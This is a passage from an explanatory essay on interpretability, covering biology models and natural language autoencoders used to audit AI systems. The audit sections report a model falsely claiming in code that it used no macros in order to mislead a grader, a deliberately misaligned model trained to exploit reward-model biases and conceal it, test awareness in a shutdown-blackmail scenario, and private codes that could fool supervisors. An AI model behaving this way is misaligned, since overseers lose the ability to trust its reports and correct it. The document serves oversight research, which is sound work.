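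Tests on new cases also offer some protection, because false lessons lead to wrong predictions. But they protect only against deception that affects the cases tested. A model could teach engineers a correct rule for sand, gravel and rock but leave out what it knows about clay, and the engineers would still pass every test that contains no clay.

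## Has looking inside scientific models taught scientists anything new?

Biology comes closest to a working version of microscope AI. Researchers train networks to predict DNA, proteins or gene activity, then study what the networks have learned. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) describes the aim as "studying the model to study the biology". A stretch of DNA means little to a human reader, so a network may well pick up patterns that biologists have missed. Biologists can check a claim drawn from a network against nature, whereas the chess study could only score players against AlphaZero's own moves.

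Some findings recover facts that biologists already knew, and others propose new hypotheses that nobody has properly tested. The most valuable findings would be new claims about biology that an experiment has confirmed. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 concern bacterial evolution, protein function, blood development and Alzheimer's disease, and none has yet produced such a claim.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, instead grade interpretability research by how precisely it recommends an action and how well it shows that the action works. They rate the AlphaZero study highly on both. But the blood case shows that a finding can be useful without adding to what people know about nature.

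### Breaking activations into features

A single number in a network's activations often takes part in many unrelated patterns, so reading the numbers one at a time tells a biologist little. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites activations in terms of more specific components, called features. It approximates a list of activations, x, as

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a direction that stays the same for every input, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero.

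*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder for a protein model with six billion weights. The autoencoder converts 2,560 activations into 16,384 features, 64 of which are active at each amino acid. To find out what a feature detects, researchers usually look at the inputs that activate it most. In this case, GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions of all 16,384 features.

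Researchers don't choose in advance which concepts an autoencoder will find, so it could find one that has no name. But it shows only what a network represents at one point in the network. Researchers use circuit tracing to work out how features in one layer affect those in later layers. They can switch off a feature and measure what changes downstream, or build a more readable replacement for part of the network and follow the connections inside it.

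### Known biology, found again

The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 to predict the next letter in DNA from all domains of life. Recognising which species a sequence comes from should help with this task. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, examined whether the model also represents how species are related.

Goodfire gave Evo 2 random stretches of the genomes of more than 2,400 bacterial species with a known family tree. Using the same gene from every species would have made close relatives' activations similar simply because their inputs were similar. The researchers averaged each species' activations at one layer, linked each species to the 27 species with the closest averages, and measured the shortest route between species through these links. The routes were generally longer between more distantly related species, except for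 the most distant pairs, almost all of which involved an unusual group of bacteria without cell walls.

Unlike those routes, the next step depended on the known tree. Goodfire fitted a ten-dimensional map so that the angle between two species matched their distance on the tree. Predicted and actual distances had a correlation of 0.98 for the species used in the fitting, and about 0.9 when the researchers left whole branches out of the fitting. The second figure is the better guide, because the first partly measures how well the map matches the data it was fitted to.

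This recovers known facts and may have a simple explanation. Related species tend to have similar DNA composition, such as how often the letters G and C appear. Goodfire could predict species' positions on the map from counts of DNA strings up to four letters long, with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore represent composition, from which an analyst who already has the tree can reconstruct ancestry. Fitting the same map to the counts alone would show how much the network adds. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* gives another reason for caution, because existing protein language models consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees on its benchmark, despite doing well at standard prediction tasks.

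Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, studied a small version of ESM2, a model that learns to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Their tool, ProtoMech, replaces one kind of processing block in each layer with sparse features. It calculates the block's output at layer ℓ as

output at layer ℓ = W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + … + W_ℓa_ℓ + b

Here a₁ holds the strengths of the features at layer 1, W₁ determines how they contribute to layer ℓ, and b is a constant. Every earlier layer has its own term, so researchers can trace an early feature's influence through the network.

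ProtoMech kept 89% of ESM2's performance at recognising protein families and 82% at predicting the effects of mutations. With an average of 150 features, less than 1% of the total, it kept 79% of the performance on families. These figures somewhat overstate how well the replacement works, because it still used the original outputs of ESM2's attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the sequence. When ProtoMech's reconstructions fed into the attention heads too, errors accumulated and performance dropped substantially.

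One circuit recognises protein kinases, enzymes that help regulate signals in cells. An early feature responds to the amino acid arginine. It feeds a feature for a three-amino-acid pattern at the enzyme's active site, and later features mark where the enzyme binds ATP, the molecule that supplies its energy. Biochemists already knew about all these sites. Tsui and colleagues interpreted the circuits by comparing them with existing annotations, a method that favours familiar findings. Their group, the AMIR Lab at Georgia Tech, acknowledges in an essay about the work that current biological knowledge limits which features people can interpret. The method can't interpret features that match no annotation, though one of these may be the most interesting.

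Tsui and colleagues also strengthened selected features to design new protein variants. For all seven proteins studied, the designs scored better on average than random mutations. But the scores were predictions from another network trained on earlier laboratory measurements, and the designs themselves have not been tested in the laboratory.

The blood case also recovered known biology, but it produced a new tool. scGPT is trained to fill in hidden values of gene activity in individual cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, looked inside it for the order in which stem cells develop into mature blood cells. The method copies weights from scGPT's attention heads, uses a small trained adaptor to turn their output into a ten-dimensional map, and adds a simple readout for each task. The adaptor is trained much as Goodfire's map was, by matching distances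 to the number of developmental steps between known cell types.

The result is a program that runs without scGPT. It ordered cells from new donors by maturity, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 with the known stages, compared with 0.33 for the best established tool. These figures ignore direction, because the program may place stem cells at either end of the order. When direction counts, its average falls to 0.25, which is still the highest. Results for sorting cells into types were mixed.

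Part of the lead may come from the adaptor, which was trained on the same kind of developmental chart that supplied the benchmark's answers. The program could still be useful to biologists, but they have not learned anything new from it about how blood forms.

### A new claim about Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* goes further by proposing something that earlier research had not established. It examines Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained to predict the next item in sequences of human DNA and methylation marks, which are chemical tags that help control gene activity. Prima Mente then used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood, with samples from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

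Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's decisions. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's decisions, and all of them closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had instead expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease.

They then tested the idea without the network. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the 11 candidates selected in at least 90% of the samples. A simple statistical formula combined these into a score for each person.

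On 25 people from a different study, the formula had an AUROC of 0.78. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen person without the disease, so guessing would give 0.5. A similar formula based on methylation scored 0.55. Goodfire also tested people with Parkinson's disease, using a version of the formula that combined fragment length with other measures. It scored 0.51, which suggests that the signal is not a general sign of brain disease.

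This is the kind of result microscope AI is meant to produce, because people can state the claim in a sentence and use it without the network. But the evidence is still limited. With only 25 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the data. If patients' samples had been stored longer and their DNA had broken down, for example, fragment length would identify patients without revealing anything about Alzheimer's. Testing on a separate study reduces this risk but does not remove it.

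Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major natural-science finding from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model adaptable to many tasks. That seems premature. The original post calls it only an early proof of concept and recommends using interpretability to choose which hypotheses to test first.

| Model | What it learned to predict | How researchers read it | Finding | Main check | Grade |
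|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Next DNA letter | Distances between activations | Bacterial family tree | Branches left out of the fitting | Known fact |
| ESM2 | Hidden amino acids | Circuit tracing | Active and binding sites | Existing annotations | Known fact |
| scGPT | Hidden gene activity | Copied weights and an adaptor | Order of blood development | New donors | Known fact, new tool |
| Pleiades | Next item in DNA and methylation data | Sparse autoencoder | Fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's | 25 people from another study | New hypothesis |

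### Patterns that do not come from nature

The main risk is that a pattern in a model may come from its training data or from the analyst's choices. In *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, Lindsey describes a search in which such a pattern nearly misled the researchers. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and the function of about half their genes is unknown. Lindsey and colleagues searched for new protein families among about 600 unexplained phage proteins, using the protein language model ESM-2. In the model's activations, about 90 of these proteins lay far from every known protein and formed 31 small clusters, as undiscovered families might.

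The researchers then searched databases of known protein sequences and found near-identical matches for 94% of the 600. Most of those matches also had no known function. Only 32 proteins had no relative, and seven of those were among the 90 that had looked new based on the model. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about five, so the model was almost no help in identifying new proteins. A final search compared the predicted three-dimensional shapes of the 32 and found no convincing new shapes.

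The model was still useful for a more modest task. A simple classifier trained on its activations assigned likely roles to 61 of the proteins with unknown roles, at a confidence level where about nine in ten of its predictions are correct. Researchers could measure the classifier's accuracy because it had learned from proteins with known roles.

Other patterns are real features of the data but do not mean what a biologist hopes. Two genes may be active together because one controls the other, or because both respond to something else. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) finds that attention in these models captures which genes are active together but provides little unique information about which gene controls which. Kendiukhov cites related work that found more than 107,000 interpretable features in scGPT and a similar model, Geneformer. But only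 6.2% of the gene-controlling proteins examined produced responses specific to the genes they regulate.

Sometimes the network has not learned the law that people hope to find in it. *From Observation to Insight* reports a real version of the planetary example from the opening section. The models predicted orbits accurately but consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics, so a better microscope could not have found the law in them.

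The analyst's choices can also make a result look stronger. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, switched off features in scGPT and Geneformer one at a time and recorded which later features changed. When the starting features had known biological meanings, 51% to 69% of the connections joined features that shared a biological description, compared with 22% to 26% for 20 starting features chosen at random. Both results were well above what shuffled connections produced, so the biological structure was real, but choosing familiar features more than doubled the apparent agreement.

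The blood study used several controls besides random features and shuffled connections, which are two useful ones. Its automated search had rejected dozens of candidate patterns before finding one that matched blood development, and a search that tries enough ideas will find one that fits by accident. Kendiukhov therefore ran the same procedure on another biological target, where it failed, and tested the blood map on new donors. The map worked on a panel of more than 564,000 cells but failed on a small set from the lung. On branches of development left out of the fitting, its correlation with the known distances was 0.45 in the large panel and 0.06 in the lung data.

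Interventions can show whether a network uses a feature. When Kendiukhov removed components one at a time from a compressed version of the blood program, four of the 64 accounted for 66% of the total damage. But with only those four left, accuracy at identifying the main branches of blood development fell from 82% to 57%, so a short list of the most important parts can leave out much of what a network does. Even when an intervention shows that a network relies on a feature, cells may not rely on it.

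Labels need testing on new data too. One Evo 2 feature appeared to detect prophages, viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. When *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on other genomes, it marked prophages cleanly in some but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turns each label written by a language model into a testable prediction. For instance, a feature labelled "zinc-binding site" should be active at such sites in proteins that were not used to choose the label.

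### What a supervisor cannot test

Microscope AI can be useful to a laboratory even if most of the hypotheses it suggests are wrong. Suppose it suggests 20, of which one is correct, and each takes a month to test. Biologists will have made a discovery within 20 months and lost only time on the 19 failures. But if engineers approve 20 levees based on equally unreliable readings, 19 may fail.

Engineers can test parts of a plan in advance. They could sample the soil under failed levees, or soak and dry clay in a laboratory to see whether it cracks. But such tests can't reproduce fifteen years of weather on a particular river. For a plan that would change a whole economy, there may be nothing comparable to test.

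Biologists could also check their tools' results against existing knowledge, such as the evolutionary tree of bacteria and the standard account of blood development. Supervisors can do this only for cases they already understand. A protein model also has no reason to mislead the people who study it, so a tool that works on protein models could still fail on a model with goals of its own.

Supervisors have an easier task than scientists in one respect. Scientists want to know whether fragment length is really connected with Alzheimer's, but a supervisor may only need to know what a model's judgement depends on. If a network approved a levee mainly because of which district kept the repair logs, engineers could reject that reason without waiting for a flood. They could check their reading of the network by changing the district's name in the input and seeing whether the network still approved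 the levee.

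## Can a model's internal states be translated into words a supervisor can trust?

Engineers who want to know what a network's assessment of a levee depends on would find it easiest to read the answer in English. A sparse autoencoder instead gives them a list of features that someone still has to label and piece together. Several research groups now train language models to translate activations into sentences. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most developed of these methods, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026. It has used NLAs in safety audits of new models before releasing them.

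### A round trip through English

Training a translator normally requires correct translations, and nobody has any for activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a second model to translate the text back. The first model, the verbaliser, receives one activation, which is a list of numbers, and writes four or five short passages about it. It receives neither the prompt that produced the activation nor the reply. The second model, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation. Both start as copies of the model being studied.

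If h is the activation, V(h) the text and R the reconstructor, training tries to reduce

error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the reconstructed ones. The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary training, because the right answer, h, is known. The verbaliser can't, because text has no gradient. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, and a smaller error earns it a higher reward.

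Minimising the error doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about h. The text is readable because of how training starts. The researchers took snippets of text, cut each one off at a random point, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a language model would probably be attending to there. The verbaliser first learned to write these summaries from activations, and the other part learned to recover activations from the summaries. After that, a KL penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting from the style it had learned. In early runs without this preparation, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

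Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is a perfect match. If guessing the average gave a total squared error of 100 and the reconstructions gave 30, the score would be 0.7. The preliminary training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

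### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

One of their examples gives Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Without intervention, the model finishes with a line about a starving rabbit. Earlier research found that a smaller Claude model picks out possible rhymes before it starts the second line. If Opus 4.6 does the same, "rabbit" should already be present at the line break, so the researchers took the activation there.

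The verbaliser's text described playful children's verse, probably building up to a joke about a rabbit. It also contained details that were not in the prompt, including a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about wearing a white jacket. The reconstructor turned the whole text back into an activation.

To test whether the part about the rabbit mattered, the researchers edited the text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other:

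Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

They then scaled Δ, added it to the model's own activation at the line break, and let the model continue. One new ending was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". When they scaled Δ up enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme.

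Adding a direction built from the word "mouse" might just make a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation of one activation and applied the resulting difference to the model. Odd answers became more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. Neither word names a number, so the edit seems to have affected something that comes before the choice of number. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

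Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the experiment establishes only that the state affects the choice. They think the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all of these would respond to the same intervention. The difference may not matter much to a supervisor who wants to predict the next answer, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know whether the model is trying to please a grader.

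### What the audits turned up

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations referred to the user's supposed native language well before the reply began, and sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. In an audit, another model, Claude Mythos Preview, broke an instruction not to use macros and added a line of code stating that it had used none. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, which the model had never mentioned.

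Auditors also want to know whether a model recognises a safety test as a test, since it might behave differently when it does. In one scenario, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Opus 4.6 declined, and in one transcript its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but an NLA explanation read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this is by sampling 50 positions from each response and counting the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found clear signs of awareness in any of the 50 explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

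Nobody can check these figures against what the model "believed", so the researchers tested whether the figures changed in the expected direction. The figures were higher in tests than in real use. In all six evaluations the researchers tried, pushing the model's activations towards evaluation awareness raised the figures, and pushing them the other way lowered them. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the figures stayed the same or fell, though several of the drops could have been noise. Šekrst and Geld object that the figures would change in the same way if the model's internal state represented only that a prompt looks artificial or follows the format of a benchmark.

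The percentages are also easy to misread. If each transcript had 50 explanations and the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would be counted as aware by mistake. In the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion, apparently because the 50 positions didn't cover the relevant part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

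An auditing game is a firmer test because the researchers know the answer. The test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, such as by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Another model, acting as auditor, had to find the cause of the odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

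The NLA's own training text contained nothing about the invented study, but both its parts started as copies of the misaligned model, so they could draw on what that model knew. Developers auditing their own models would have the same advantage. Still, at least 85% of these audits failed. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. When auditors could search the early training documents, searching worked well and adding an NLA did not help.

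### Why a good reconstruction can contain false claims

The invented white jacket shows the method's main weakness. Šekrst and Geld argue that the round trip tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether the text describes it correctly. Suppose the verbaliser writes that a levee "stands on clay and dates from 1962". If the reconstructor uses only the mention of clay, a wrong date will not change the score, so training does not penalise the error.

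In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested this on a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the changes made it noticeably worse, although the explanations as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance. Paraphrasing the text made little difference to the score, while hiding the content words ruined it, so the score came from the general gist. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test often missed claims that did matter. In a check on a topic known to be present in the activation, the test detected the topic only 28% of the time.

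A false claim can also be useful to the reconstructor. The verbaliser and reconstructor can develop a private code in which "dates from 1962" stands for something else. Milli and colleagues observed this when a teacher and a student network trained together. Dingeto looked for such codes in small artificial stories, where the true content of each activation was known exactly, and found them in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto exposed the codes by substituting a reconstructor that had not been trained on this verbaliser's output. The new reconstructor could still use the true claims, but the share of coded claims that affected its reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

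Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the Claude NLAs by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes hidden in spelling, word order or punctuation. But a paraphrase of "dates from 1962" keeps the date, so a code made of false facts could survive all three changes. Swapping the reconstructor, as Dingeto did, would be a better check for such a code.

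They also measured how often the explanations were wrong about the text the model was reading. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this effect is weak evidence about any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Anthropic's auditors therefore read explanations for their themes, give more weight to repeated claims, and confirm important findings by other methods.

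These rules are sensible, but they help least with details, which are what a supervisor most needs. Engineers would have thought of a theme like "flood risk" anyway, but they might not have thought of details like "clay, fifteen years, a wet spring". The rules also come from claims about the input text, which people can look up, and it is unknown whether they hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

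Verbal explanations of a model's activations can easily lose the details of how it worked through a mathematics problem. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) made three open models answer competition problems without writing out any steps, and translated the activation just before each answer into words. On the 123 easiest problems, 76% of the explanations for the model Gemma's right answers, and 14% of those for its wrong answers, contained at least a hint of how it might have got there. Only 16% of the explanations for right answers, and one of the 78 for wrong answers, looked like a chain of reasoning.

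Even the hints may not come from the model's reasoning. A verbaliser that could infer the problem from the activation could make up a plausible method. Hu and Greenblatt had another language model write fake explanations from the problem statement alone, and the best of ten fakes gave as good a reconstruction as the real explanation. The reconstructions were also coarse. In one set of problems that differed only in the price of a can of soup, the average activation approximated each activation better than any of the three NLAs' reconstructions did.

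Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried penalising false claims in training, using a language model to check each explanation against the source text. When they applied the penalty throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims, but apparently because it had become vague. For example, it described a passage advertising a Korean language event as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the penalty only briefly at the end worked better and substantially improved accuracy.

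However, the checking model was instructed to ignore claims it couldn't verify, including those about the model's inner state. The penalty therefore corrects only what people could have checked, as with the human labels that Barnes described. More ordinary training doesn't solve this either. On tests of mathematical method and of when a book was written, Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs got worse after the first 100 of 500 training steps, even as reconstruction improved.

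Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead. Small components added during training force the model to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. People can then check the verbaliser's claims against the classifier. In a small language model, a classifier trained afterwards gave true claims higher scores than false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the change. But developers have to choose the facts in advance, so the method can't help with patterns nobody has thought of.

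### Putting questions to an activation

An NLA writes whatever helps the reconstruction, which may not be what the supervisor wants to know. LatentQA, an older approach introduced by Pan and colleagues in 2024, lets people ask questions about a model's activations. A language model receives another model's activations along with a question, such as what tone the assistant is using. The training answers came from conversations in which a known instruction had set the tone, so LatentQA, unlike an NLA, needs labelled data.

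Early versions handled a narrow range of questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations the oracle received. The last kind can be made from any text, so it needs no labels. Training an activation oracle also takes little compute. The oracle for an eight-billion-weight model took ten hours on one high-end processor, whereas the main training phase for a 27-billion-weight model's NLA took a day and a half on sixteen.

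*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) adds a stage that people can inspect. An encoder compresses the activations into a small number of active concepts, and a decoder predicts the text that follows from those concepts. This training needs no labels either, because ordinary web text provides the text to predict. If the decoder later answers a question about the model, people can see which concepts it received, whereas an activation oracle gives only its answer.

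The translator can also guess an answer from the question. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian could say yes because the question makes it sound likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that oracles they had built from an NLA invented confident answers, and that the oracles' scores shifted by up to ten percentage points with the wording of the question. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could hardly predict which of two answers a model was about to give, with an AUROC of 0.55. Hu and Greenblatt got an oracle to produce excellent-looking solutions to mathematics problems, but it did so just as often when the model itself had got the problem badly wrong.

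The oracle had probably worked out what the problem was and solved it on its own. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses the term "text inversion" for this kind of shortcut, in which the oracle rebuilds the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that. The answer may be correct, but a supervisor could have got it by giving the text to any good language model. Many tests cannot detect this shortcut. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that popular methods of this type can succeed on the data sets used in earlier work without access to the model's internals.

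### Does reading beat asking?

A fair comparison needs a fact that the researchers know and the model won't state. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to keep such facts secret. One model gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it. Another answers as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) and denies knowing the user's gender. A third follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, then tries to guess the secret.

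A model that refuses to reveal its secret when asked directly will often do so if researchers begin its reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue. Using this method, or a similar one in which the model writes the user's next message, the auditor found over 90% of the secrets for gender and for encoded instructions. Methods that read activations also helped, though less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations then. On everyday prompts, where the model was using its secret, reading the internals clearly improved the auditor's guesses.

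Activation oracles narrowed the gap. Karvonen and colleagues report 21% accuracy on the hidden word, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals, and 59% on encoded instructions, compared with 52%. The oracles equalled or beat the best questioning tricks on two of the three secrets. They also recovered some facts that were not in the prompt. In another test, researchers trained models on the biographies of invented people and then gave them only a name. Oracles for three open models could identify details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% before oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 could do so 35% of the time.

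Reading a model's internals can reveal hidden facts, but in these tests, giving the model the start of a sentence to finish often works just as well. That may be because the secrets were only lightly trained. Cywiński and colleagues used a single short round of training, and a model with better defences might not finish the sentence. But such training may also make secrets unusually easy to read from the activations, where the word "gold" stands out even when nothing in the conversation is about gold.

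*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, the model Gemma, explaining a piece of code, gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such experiments and asked a strong language model to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it had only the transcript, and sometimes it had an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder as well.

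None of the tools improved the predictor's predictions, and this held for both models under study and for predictors from three companies. The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the feature did cause the behaviour, they stated the connection only 0.6% of the time. Engineers who read "district 12" and "approve" in an explanation would still have to test whether the district affected the decision.

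The test excludes cases where no such edit is possible, though reading internals would be most valuable there. But poor results on cases people can check are a bad sign for the excluded ones. The same paper also questions how much the audits gained from NLAs. The researchers described four puzzling behaviours from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, leaving out the causes, and asked two older Claude models to guess them. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. An auditor with three guesses would also still have to find out which is right.

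The best evidence that reading a model's activations can reveal more than asking it questions comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked it to identify the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. They then asked the same model again, but replaced each text with NLA explanations of the activations the model had produced while reading it. The model did better with the explanations under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. It had apparently picked up clues about the author that it did not use when answering from the text itself.

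Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than either by simply reading the text, so a supervisor with a stronger model available could have skipped the NLA. But a supervisor of the strongest model has no better model to ask, and that is the case that worries Barnes and Christiano. The experiment also used facts that people had already recorded, so it doesn't show that an NLA could convey a pattern for which people have no words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a model may have a hidden trigger for some behaviour that it cannot put into words, even though other tools can detect it.

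### One activation at a time

An NLA describes what a model's activation represents at one layer, at one point in one text. Most of what the model has learned is in its weights and does not appear in that activation. Imitative generalisation searches for a manual that would state one rule about levees for all rivers, whereas an NLA can at best report that the model is treating a particular levee as likely to fail, and perhaps mention clay.

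Bazzani and Mossing widened the verbaliser's input to include activations from 28 layers and a weighted average from earlier in the text, which improved results on most of their tests. Averaging over long stretches still lost some information. A secret word that showed up strongly at one position faded as the stretch grew, whereas signs that a model had made up a result became clearer until the stretch extended beyond the invented passage.

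Reading everything would also be a lot of work. The Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens for each activation, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce about five million tokens of explanation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full. A supervisor has to choose what to show the model and then which activations to read. In a typical successful audit of the misaligned Haiku, the auditor first got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the activations from that reply. Engineers would likewise have to show their network an ageing levee on clay after a wet spring, but they have no reason to try that combination.

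## Would better-informed supervisors judge well enough and fast enough?

Suppose the engineers do think to show their network an ageing levee on clay, and a translation of its activations mentions failure after a wet spring. The report helps only if three conditions hold, and critics doubt all of them. The tools must have recovered enough of what the network knows for the report to be meaningful. The engineers must judge the bill better with the report than without it, and they must reach their verdict while it can still affect the decision.

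### How much of a network can people recover?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023) argues against the plan to list every feature in a network and look for dangerous ones. Segerie objects that a feature is not dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may only show that the network can recognise a gun. People worry about broad abilities, such as hacking or flattering users, which arise from many ordinary parts working together. Even small networks are hard to explain. In one study of a two-layer model, researchers refined their hypothesis four times and recovered only 86% of the model's performance.

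Such percentages can also make an explanation look better than it is. A commenter on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* discussed a well-known study of curve detectors in a vision network, which had explained about half of the loss. The commenter thought the study had probably explained well under 10% of the information in that part of the network, because the first gains in performance take much less knowledge than the last ones. Learning the levee pattern would be one of those last gains. The pattern concerns only one kind of ground and one kind of spring, so a network that had never learned it would predict rivers almost as well, and an explanation could recover 99% of the performance without including it.

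Segerie is especially doubtful about microscope AI. Go players learn from programs by studying their moves, not their weights, and nobody would expect to learn an abstract branch of mathematics by dissecting the mathematician Terence Tao's brain. A search will find a fact that is already on the internet, while finding one that nobody has recorded takes experiments, which require an agent. The remaining possibility is a regularity hidden in data that people already have. Segerie thinks people could hardly read such a regularity out of the weights, and that a network able to find deep truths without exploring might be too capable to be safe.

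The levee pattern is a regularity of this remaining kind, so the argument shows that the microscope's task is hard but doesn't show that it is impossible. The grandmaster study is a partial counterexample, though it had no control group.

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, replied that nobody can list the uses of a breakthrough before it happens, just as Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Segerie answered that this defence would support any research. In a later review, Segerie withdrew some claims and became more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders.

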